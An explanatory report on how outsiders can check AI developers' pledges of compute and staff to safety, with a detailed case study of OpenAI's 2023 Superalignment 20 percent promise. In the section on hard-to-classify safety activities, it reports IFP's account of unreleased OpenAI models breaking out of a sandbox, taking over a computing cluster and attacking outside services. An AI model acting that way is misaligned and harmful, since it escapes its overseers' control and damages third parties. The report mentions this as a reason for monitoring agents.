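# Measuring and verifying whether AI developers keep their pledges of resources to safety

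## What developers promise and why outsiders cannot simply look it up

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some have publicly promised to put part of their resources into making AI safe. A resource pledge is a promise that names an amount or share of computing power, staff or money. The best known is probably OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power.

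No public register records whether AI developers keep their pledges. The figures needed to check are in the companies' usage logs, payrolls and project budgets, which they rarely publish. Developers also have a commercial reason to fall short, because chips running safety experiments can't be used to build the next product at the same time. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies and investors will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers have to outpace their competitors to earn that money back.

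### What developers use compute for

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. People measure it in GPU-hours (one chip used or reserved for one hour), in arithmetic operations, or by cost. Since developers use a mix of chips, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They drew around 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI rents nearly all of these chips from cloud companies.

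Some of this capacity goes to inference, which means running trained models for customers or the company's own employees. Some goes to R&D, which includes experiments, data generation and training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. It also estimates that most of the 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments, such as training a small model to test an idea, and less went to the final training runs of released models. Safety researchers need the same kind of compute for their work, so they compete for it with everyone else at the company.

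Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a finer breakdown, with made-up but plausible numbers for one company. Capabilities R&D, the work that makes models able to do more, takes 64 percent of all compute. Serving customers takes 21 percent, including 2 percent whose results feed back into training. Safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for misuse, take 4 percent. Other R&D takes 4 percent, and 7 percent stands idle. If all of the other R&D is safety research, the company could describe this same allocation as giving safety 4 percent of its compute, 8 percent if it counts the classifiers, or about 6 percent if it leaves them out and divides by R&D compute alone.

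Compute is useless without people to plan the experiments, and those people are nearly useless without compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Doubling compute while keeping labour constant multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, while doubling both doubles progress. The exponents are a modelling choice and the model is about AI progress in general, but something similar plausibly holds for safety research, so a company could deliver all the chips it promised to a team too small to use them.

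Money buys both compute and staff, and the sums are large. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so one percentage point of that budget is worth $500 million. The share that goes to safety can also differ across money, compute and staff. For example, a developer might devote a small share of its compute to safety but a large share of its staff. Anthropic has cautioned that a share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training does, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

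### What safety research is

Safety researchers study whether an AI system will behave as its makers intend and how much damage it could do, and they develop ways to prevent that damage. For example, in mechanistic interpretability, researchers trace which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour, which can help them check whether the model's stated reasoning matches how it reached its answer. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system, so that the company knows what safeguards it needs. Researchers also build "model organisms" of misalignment by deliberately training a model to have a bad trait, such as deceiving its users, and then testing whether their methods can detect or remove it.

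Capabilities work makes models able to do more or cheaper to build. It includes better training algorithms, better data and bigger training runs. Safety and capabilities work overlap. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the page describing its alignment team, lists among the team's tasks methods and datasets for training its model Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Harmlessness is a safety aim, while helpfulness is also what customers pay for. A company can truthfully describe such mixed-purpose work as either safety or capabilities. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, which suits their purpose of verifying a slowdown in AI development. A company reporting on a safety pledge has an incentive to count the same projects as safety.

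### Four things a checker has to know

Anyone judging a resource pledge needs to know how much the company delivered, what total a pledged share is measured against, what the company counted as "safety", and what it would have spent without the pledge.

Developers usually do not publish how much of their compute or staff goes to safety. A company's own logs show which team ran which job on which chips, and its payroll shows who works where. A cloud provider can see how much capacity a developer rents, but would not normally know which project each job belonged to. One exception to the lack of published figures is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of R&D compute in one week of July. Staff numbers are also hard to get. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future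 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, asked developers to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety.

Outsiders can at least estimate the base of a percentage pledge, which is the developer's total computing capacity. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time, and even so Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Suppose OpenAI had pledged 10 percent of that total and a checker knew that safety work used 150,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 12 percent of the low estimate and about 7 percent of the high one, so the checker could not tell whether the company had kept the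 pledge. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the AI lab and its other businesses. Estimates also depend on what counts as a developer's capacity. Cloud partners run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the effect of counting or excluding that capacity at around 10 to 25 percent.

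The company decides which projects count as safety, and only its staff can compare that label with the work. It normally publishes team names and research areas, but not the hours or chips behind each. An outsider can read the resulting papers and form a view of what a team does, but cannot tell from them how the company classified projects it never wrote up or engineering work that serves several purposes.

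No log records what resources a developer would have given to safety without its pledge. The nearest thing to a record would be the budget that managers had planned before the pledge and whatever they wrote about changing it, but companies do not publish those. They do sometimes explain why they fund safety research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its safety and interpretability research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and that it keeps such work inside the company for this reason. If the research partly pays for itself, some of it would presumably continue without a pledge, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

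### Disclosure has shrunk

For a few years developers published a fair amount about how they built their models, but they now disclose less. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations of several of their most resource-intensive models. Analysts can still estimate training compute from hardware and usage patterns, but they have no comparable way to estimate the share of compute that went to safety.

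The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, shows the same reversal. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which used different indicators and added new companies in 2025. But the paper also found that companies were withholding information they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

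The largest developers disclose almost nothing about compute. Nine of the index's indicators cover the hardware and computation behind a company's flagship model, including how the company allocates its compute. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0 percent on these indicators and Google scored 11 percent. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 100 percent. They are not frontier developers and may have less to lose from disclosure, but their scores suggest that companies can report such figures when they want to.

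The scores predate Anthropic's measurements of September 2026, which the company introduced by saying that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". In the same post it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the United Nations' scientific advisers, had already argued that compute is easier to verify because it is physical and measurable, and because only a few companies have much of it. The obstacle to verifying a developer's total compute is therefore mostly access. Verifying how much of it went to safety is harder, because measuring the compute an experiment used does not show whether the experiment was about safety.

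### Four grades of evidence

Because the internal records are closed, people argue about pledges using evidence that varies widely in quality. This evidence falls into four grades, roughly from weak to strong.

A company's own statement is the easiest evidence to obtain. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company has made significant progress and adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index went further, concluding that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how those companies act, and that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. However, it based this on commercial conduct and positions on legislation, not on counts of chips or researchers. A precise figure deserves more weight than a sentence in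 a blog post if the company would be legally liable for publishing a false one.

Indirect outside evidence uses a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for one outsiders cannot see. Epoch AI's estimates from power figures and spending reports are one example. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* is another. It collected the titles of the developers' publications and used a language model to estimate how likely each was to be about safety. The paper warns that the gap it found between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, should be discounted, because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on the company's front page. Outsiders can repeat and criticise such work, which is an advantage over a company's assurance. But publication counts do not directly measure compute or staff time, so using them to estimate either needs separate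 justification.

Insider testimony comes from people who saw the allocation or took part in it. Brockman, a serving officer, gave a figure for compute spending, which bears on the base. Former employees can be freer to talk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and, Mills reports, now argues that the leading companies should not use their vast computing power to improve models. He may know things that no proxy can reveal, but he also has a strong view on the question, and his firsthand knowledge of the company ends in 2024.

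The best grade of evidence is an audited record: figures from the company's systems that an independent party has traced back to the underlying logs and is free to report on. For safety resources, this remains largely a proposal. Access alone is not enough, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, not whether the company had kept a pledge. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its high-level conclusions. Readers therefore get a judgement from someone who saw the evidence, which is more useful than a press release, but they cannot check it. They also have to trust the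 evaluator, and Mills describes a "trust gap" arising from close ties and shared funders between the industry and some evaluators.

### Broken, kept, or too vague to judge

Suppose a company promised a share p of a stated base by a stated date, and the evidence shows that it delivered a share between L and U. If U is below p, the company broke the pledge, because even the most generous reading of the evidence falls short. If L is at least p, it kept the pledge. If p lies between L and U, the promise is clear but the evidence is not precise enough to tell whether the company kept it, though better records could settle the question.

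A pledge is too vague to judge if its wording gives no p, no base, or no date. For example, no quantity of chips or researchers could contradict a company's promise to "invest heavily in safety", so opening its books would not show whether it kept the promise. The wording of such a pledge doesn't support calling it broken because the company seems careless, or kept because the company publishes a lot of safety papers.

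*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen AI companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. Twelve earned the point for advancing AI safety research. That point is all or nothing, so a company with a handful of safety researchers could earn the same score as one with hundreds. Only two earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. The others may have neglected this commitment, or they may just have disclosed too little to earn the point. The paper concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and some mechanism for public verification.

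## Turning a pledge into a testable claim: OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team would work on, which was how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Ten months later the company disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to a fifth, while OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. Both accounts could be true, because the announcement can be read in several ways, and the most demanding reading requires at least forty times as much compute as the least demanding.

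### A checklist for reading a pledge

A checker should start from the company's own dated text, because news reports and later summaries tend to drop qualifiers. The text needs to supply six things:

- the quantity, including its unit (chips, GPU-hours, dollars or people)
- the base, if the quantity is a share
- the period over which the company will deliver it
- the recipient, such as a named team or an outside organisation
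- the purpose, meaning the work that counts
- the start date

For each item, the checker notes whether the company stated it, implied it or left it out. If an item is missing or ambiguous, the checker lists every reasonable reading and works out how much compute each would require before looking at the evidence. Someone who settles on one reading first can get almost any verdict, since a critic will tend to choose the reading with the largest commitment and the company the one with the smallest.

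### The announcement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise twice. In the opening paragraph, the company says it is starting the team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it repeats the 20% figure and adds a time period and a purpose.

| Item | OpenAI's words | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "20%" | The unit |
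| Base | "the compute we've secured to date" | The size of the base, and whether it includes chips on order |
| Period | "over the next four years" | A schedule within the four years |
| Recipient | "this effort", with "many teams to contribute" | The Superalignment team's own share |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | A rule for deciding which projects qualify |
| Start date | None | An explicit date, though the post is dated 5 July 2023 |

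The words "to date" limit the base to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it acquired later do not enlarge the promise. For a company whose compute multiplies every year, a fifth of the compute secured by that date soon becomes much less than a fifth of its total. Many people missed this limit or left it out. The Decoder correctly reported a fifth of "today's secured computing power", but the South China Morning Post's headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

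The word "secured" is less clear. A rental contract signed in early 2023 could cover chips that would not start running until 2025. If such contracts count, the base is larger than the set of chips OpenAI was using in July 2023. OpenAI has not said how large the base was under either definition.

The size of the pledge depends on whether compute is counted in chips or GPU-hours. If OpenAI had secured a number of chips, dedicating a fifth of them over four years would most naturally mean that safety researchers could use that fifth for all four years. If it had secured a fixed block of GPU-hours, researchers would have a fifth of that block to use within four years. The second promise would be a quarter the size of the first if the block equaled one year's use of all the chips.

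The announcement is looser about who would receive the compute than many people remember. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected other teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. The purpose is narrower, because OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. Someone reading the post in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that the 20 percent was not for those existing efforts.

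AIwire also reports that Leike said most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. That team presumably already had some compute, and nothing in the announcement prevents OpenAI from counting that compute towards the 20 percent.

### How much each reading requires

Suppose OpenAI's capacity is 1 unit in 2023, the first year, and triples each year. Over four years it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. If the pledge means a fifth of all compute over the four years, researchers get 8 unit-years. If it means a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, they get 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 unit-years, or 2 percent of the total. If it means a single fifth spread evenly over the four years, they get 5 percent of the 2023 capacity each year, which adds up to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 unit-years, or 0.5 percent of the total.

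The electricity used by OpenAI's computing did roughly triple each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports from the company's disclosures. Its spending on compute has also grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But newer chips provide more computation per watt and per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity, in H100-equivalents, rose from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.74 million, or about fourfold a year. Since OpenAI promised compute and not electricity, fourfold growth is the better assumption, so the total becomes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 unit-years.

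| Reading | Unit-years needed if capacity triples | Share of four-year total if capacity triples | Share of four-year total if capacity quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute for four years | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.8 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The last two readings require the same number of unit-years at either growth rate because their base is fixed. If capacity quadruples, the requirement under the first reading rises to 17 unit-years, 85 times the requirement under the last. Both growth rates come from 2024 and 2025, and the pledge runs until July 2027. However, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute budget again in 2026.

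Counting chips on order gives a result in between. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had contracts for 1 unit of compute in the first year and 3 units in each of the next three. The base would be 10 unit-years, and OpenAI would have promised 2 of them. That is 5 percent of the four-year total if compute triples each year and 2.4 percent if it quadruples. These contract figures are invented, and only OpenAI and its suppliers could provide the real ones.

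The smaller readings of the pledge can be expressed in chips. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and was probably running fewer in July of that year. A fifth of 103,000 is 20,600, or about 1.2 percent of what the company had at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant one year's use of 20,600 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could have kept it by giving safety researchers its entire end-of-2025 fleet for a little over four days. If it meant their use for all four years, that would have taken about 17 days.

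If OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold each year, the chips that made up 20 percent of it in July 2023 would make up 5 percent a year later and about 1 percent a year after that. Setting them aside was therefore a big sacrifice only at the start, and the test of whether OpenAI would give up compute it badly wanted for other work is mostly what it did in the first year.

### What the team received

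The main evidence about that year is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which relied on about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The sources also said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget was far below 20 percent. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and according to the sources, others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control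 a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote something similar under his own name, saying that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. The sources disagree about when and why the shortage developed, but in both accounts the team did not receive the promised 20 percent.

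OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute, so at least part of the shortfall came from the company's choices and not from a lack of experiments to run. The low budget alone would be weaker evidence of the company's intentions, because a team of about 25 people might have been unable to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or perhaps "1% or 2%" for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI never chose a definition internally either, an auditor with full access to its logs could measure the team's compute use but would have no official target to compare it with.

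Those percentages were examples of a possible schedule. A later report of what the team actually got comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who put its share at 1 to 2 percent in their 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, the subject of a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). How much compute that represents depends on which total they meant. If they meant the July 2023 stock, the team got less than even the 5 percent reading requires. If they meant whatever OpenAI was running at the time, the amount would have grown with the fleet. At fourfold annual growth, 2 percent of the fleet in May 2024 equals about 6 percent of the July 2023 stock, which is slightly above the 5 percent rate but far below 20 percent.

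### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman with twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but in their question they left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety.

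Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded for the company. OpenAI wrote that it had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources it "had secured", to be provided over "a multi-year period". It said it continued to uphold the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". In that passage, OpenAI did not say what percentage it had delivered, give a schedule or specify a number of chips. The senators' request for the actual percentage did not apply because OpenAI had answered yes.

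The reply partly matches the original pledge. The words "had secured" still limit the 20 percent to compute secured by 2023, but a reader who did not know the original could easily miss this. Digital Watch's summary left the limit out, describing the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. OpenAI also had some basis for denying that the compute was for one team only, because it had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and most readers would have expected the team to get a large part of it.

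The purpose stated in OpenAI's 2024 reply does not match its 2023 promise. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described its work on the safety of current models as separate. The reply described a commitment to AI safety, which includes both. This change would allow OpenAI to count work it was already doing in 2023 and had not presented as part of the promise. The reply also replaced four years with "a multi-year period", which has no definite end.

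Altman gave a third version on 1 August 2024. In a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces, he wrote that "as we said last july" the company was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. This version omits "secured" and, taken literally, promises much more than the original because it covers chips OpenAI bought later. But Altman presented it as a restatement, so it is weak evidence that the company had taken on a new obligation.

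### No later accounting

OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how much of the 20 percent it had delivered by late 2026. Two of its later safety statements could be mistaken for such an account. OpenAI (2024) listed ten safety practices on 21 May, the same day Kahn's article appeared. It wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment would only increase, but did not mention the pledge or give any figure for compute.

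In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. This figure has a different base and purpose from the 20 percent in the pledge. If monitored inference took up 10 percent of OpenAI's compute, for example, monitoring would take another 2 percent. Monitoring is also a safeguard on current models, a kind of work that OpenAI distinguished from superintelligence alignment in 2023. Under the 2024 description, however, the company could count monitoring toward the pledge.

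### A verdict for each reading

OpenAI did not write the promise many people remember, which is a fifth of all its compute for four years. If Altman's 2024 post did commit the company to that, it has almost certainly fallen far behind. Kahn's evidence can't show this, because the team existed for only about ten months, and those months make up around 2 percent of the four-year total if capacity triples each year, and less if it grows faster. But if OpenAI had delivered little by December 2026, it would have to give safety roughly half its compute from then until July 2027 to catch up, and nothing it has published suggests that it is giving that much.

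If Kahn's sources are right and the promise was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke it. This holds even for the smallest amount the promise could mean, a fifth of one year's use of the 2023 stock. To receive that much in the roughly ten and a half months before OpenAI disbanded it, the team would have needed an average of about 23 percent of the stock, and the sources say it never had anything close to 20 percent. Leaving most of the compute until the fourth year would not have kept the promise either, because OpenAI disbanded the team in the first.

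On the reading closest to the text, OpenAI promised to make a fifth of its 2023 stock of compute available throughout the four years for work on superintelligence alignment by any team. OpenAI probably missed this in the first year. The Superalignment team was its main effort on the problem and got far less than a fifth, so to keep the pledge, other teams would have had to use most of the promised compute for the same purpose. That's possible but unlikely, given that the company was refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute. The quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to July 2024, with the projects they covered, would show whether OpenAI kept the pledge that year. Kahn's evidence does not cover the period after May 2024.

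If OpenAI instead promised superintelligence alignment a single total amount of compute by July 2027, on any schedule, it has not broken the promise yet. Its fleet has grown so large that it could deliver the full amount in the last few months without giving up much. The wording allows this reading, though it is a strained one for an announcement meant to show how seriously the company took the problem.

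OpenAI's 2024 description of the pledge is the easiest to satisfy. Without an end date, it is too vague to break. With the original deadline of July 2027, OpenAI would probably keep it. If OpenAI had devoted 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety at the end of 2025, the share Anthropic later estimated for itself, that would have been about 52,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 times as much as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023. OpenAI's share may be lower than Anthropic's, but it also has considerable freedom in what it counts as safety. Its May 2024 list of safety practices attributed some of its models' improved safety to "building smarter models", which make fewer factual errors. If the compute used to build smarter models counts, OpenAI could hardly fail to reach 20 percent of its 2023 compute.

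## Deciding what counts as safety work

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on whether making a model smarter counts as making it safer. Other developers face the same question, because much of what they call safety work also helps them improve or sell their models. A company with complete and honest records can therefore report very different safety totals depending on how it classifies projects.

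### Seven activities that are hard to classify

To train a model on human feedback, a company shows people pairs of answers, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer answers that don't insult them or help someone commit a poisoning, which makes the model safer, but they also prefer correct answers and working code, which makes it a better product. Both improvements come from the same training run, and the usage log doesn't show how much of the run went to each.

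If interpretability researchers discover why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic, their colleagues can use the finding to train a better model. The manager who approves the project can't know in advance whether this will happen. Dangerous-capability tests can have a similar side effect. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to avoid underestimating the danger, and the tools and practice problems they build for this can also help train models.

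Safeguard classifiers are less likely to make the main model more capable, but running one is not research. The compute they use grows with the number of customer requests, so a company that doubled its sales would roughly double this part of its safety compute without learning anything new.

Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. They have good reason to. The US think tank IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services. But good monitoring also lets a company give its agents more capabilities work than it would otherwise risk.

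Information security keeps thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, which any business would do. Because security takes many staff but few AI chips, counting it as safety could matter a lot for a pledge of money or people but hardly at all for a pledge of compute.

In automated safety research, AI models do the research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open safety problem. The models achieved a 97 percent performance improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Although this was safety research, a company could use the same agents and much of the same software for experiments on making models more capable. It is therefore hard to say whether the compute used to build that software should count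 as a safety resource.

### Four classification rules

The simplest approach is to classify work by its stated purpose. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it pledged compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites another example, a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D spending go to safety and ethical use. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. Unless these categories are defined further, they also sort work by purpose. The Frascati Manual, used for official research statistics, similarly defines R&D partly by its aim of increasing knowledge. A purpose rule can be applied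 before a project's results are known, but it relies on the company's own account of its purposes.

Classifying by team is easier to check, because payrolls and usage logs already record who works where and who ran each job. The Future of Life Institute used this approach when it asked developers to name their technical safety teams and count the staff. So did people who read OpenAI's pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team. But a company can change the total by redrawing its organisation chart. The total also leaves out safety work by engineers on product teams and includes everything the safety team does, even help with a product launch.

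A third option is to classify work by its effects on models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Under this definition, a method that improves safety scores only because it makes a model better at everything is not safety research. One of the options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) also relies on effects. Under a legal minimum for safety compute, auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the minimum to reflect those gains. The group slightly preferred having companies publish the work, which would make it mostly unnecessary to classify it.

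Dean and Larsen propose counting any work that benefits capabilities as capabilities work, however much it also helps safety. The AI Futures Project, a research group that produces AI forecasts and policy proposals, published their rule in November 2026. Under this rule, a checker doesn't have to decide how to divide mixed-purpose work, but still has to decide whether the work benefits capabilities.

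### The Westover and Sheffield definition

A more selective definition comes from Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which they posted on 17 November, the date on Dean and Larsen's proposal. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, through legislation or voluntary commitments. For this they need a standard definition of "capabilities activities", and they want it to meet three conditions:

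- If companies spend much less compute on these activities, AI progress slows substantially.
- This remains true when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label.
- Reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield point out that classifying all work by AI companies as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. They still exclude some activities from that category so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

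The definition of capabilities excludes categories such as "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" presumably keeps a company from claiming the exclusion for general training that also makes its model safer. Without that limit, a developer could call almost any training run a safety activity, and the definition would fail the second condition.

Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. A researcher who works out a better algorithm on a whiteboard may speed up AI progress considerably, but a limit on compute would not stop this, however the categories are defined. Westover and Sheffield do not claim that their categories can be used to tell whether an activity will really improve capabilities, because they think the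 boundaries are too fuzzy.

Dean and Larsen wrote their rule for the same purpose, and Larsen gave feedback on Westover and Sheffield's draft. Both pairs lean towards over-counting capabilities. They differ mainly in what a checker has to find out. Westover and Sheffield want experts to be able to agree on a label without agreeing on the work's effect, which points towards sorting by kind of activity, whereas Dean and Larsen start from the effect. If an interpretability project made training slightly faster, Westover and Sheffield could plausibly still count it as a narrow safety activity, but under Dean and Larsen's basic rule it would be capabilities work.

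Dean and Larsen are not entirely consistent about what counts as capabilities compute. They first define it as having "any positive capabilities effects", but later exclude R&D if its side effects on capabilities are "minimal" and internal inference if they are not "significant". A project with a small capabilities benefit therefore counts under some of these wordings and not others. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give and argue that the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else. That is reasonable for verifying a slowdown, but less helpful for checking a pledge, where moving a few small projects across the line could decide whether the company kept it.

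Both definitions are also limited for this use because work outside capabilities is not necessarily safety work. It also includes product development and serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the 4 percent of compute that goes to R&D without capability benefits could include work on a billing assistant. A checker would need another rule to identify safety projects, most likely one based on their purpose.

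If experts find the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would also consider dropping the exclusion for narrow safety activities, for narrow product development, or for both. Dropping the safety exclusion would make a limit on capabilities easier to enforce. But a checker should not copy this fallback, because it would move all safety research into the capabilities total, and every company would appear to do none.

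### What Safetywashing measured

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They tested how easily this could happen by checking whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, and its value for each model became that model's capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical,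 and 0 means they are unrelated. For the 21 models whose training compute was known or could be estimated, they also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by compute.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences track capability closely. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capabilities and 79.8 percent with training compute. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, had correlations of 62.1 and 61.5 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. A company could therefore improve its score on either test by training a bigger model, and advertise the result as better alignment.

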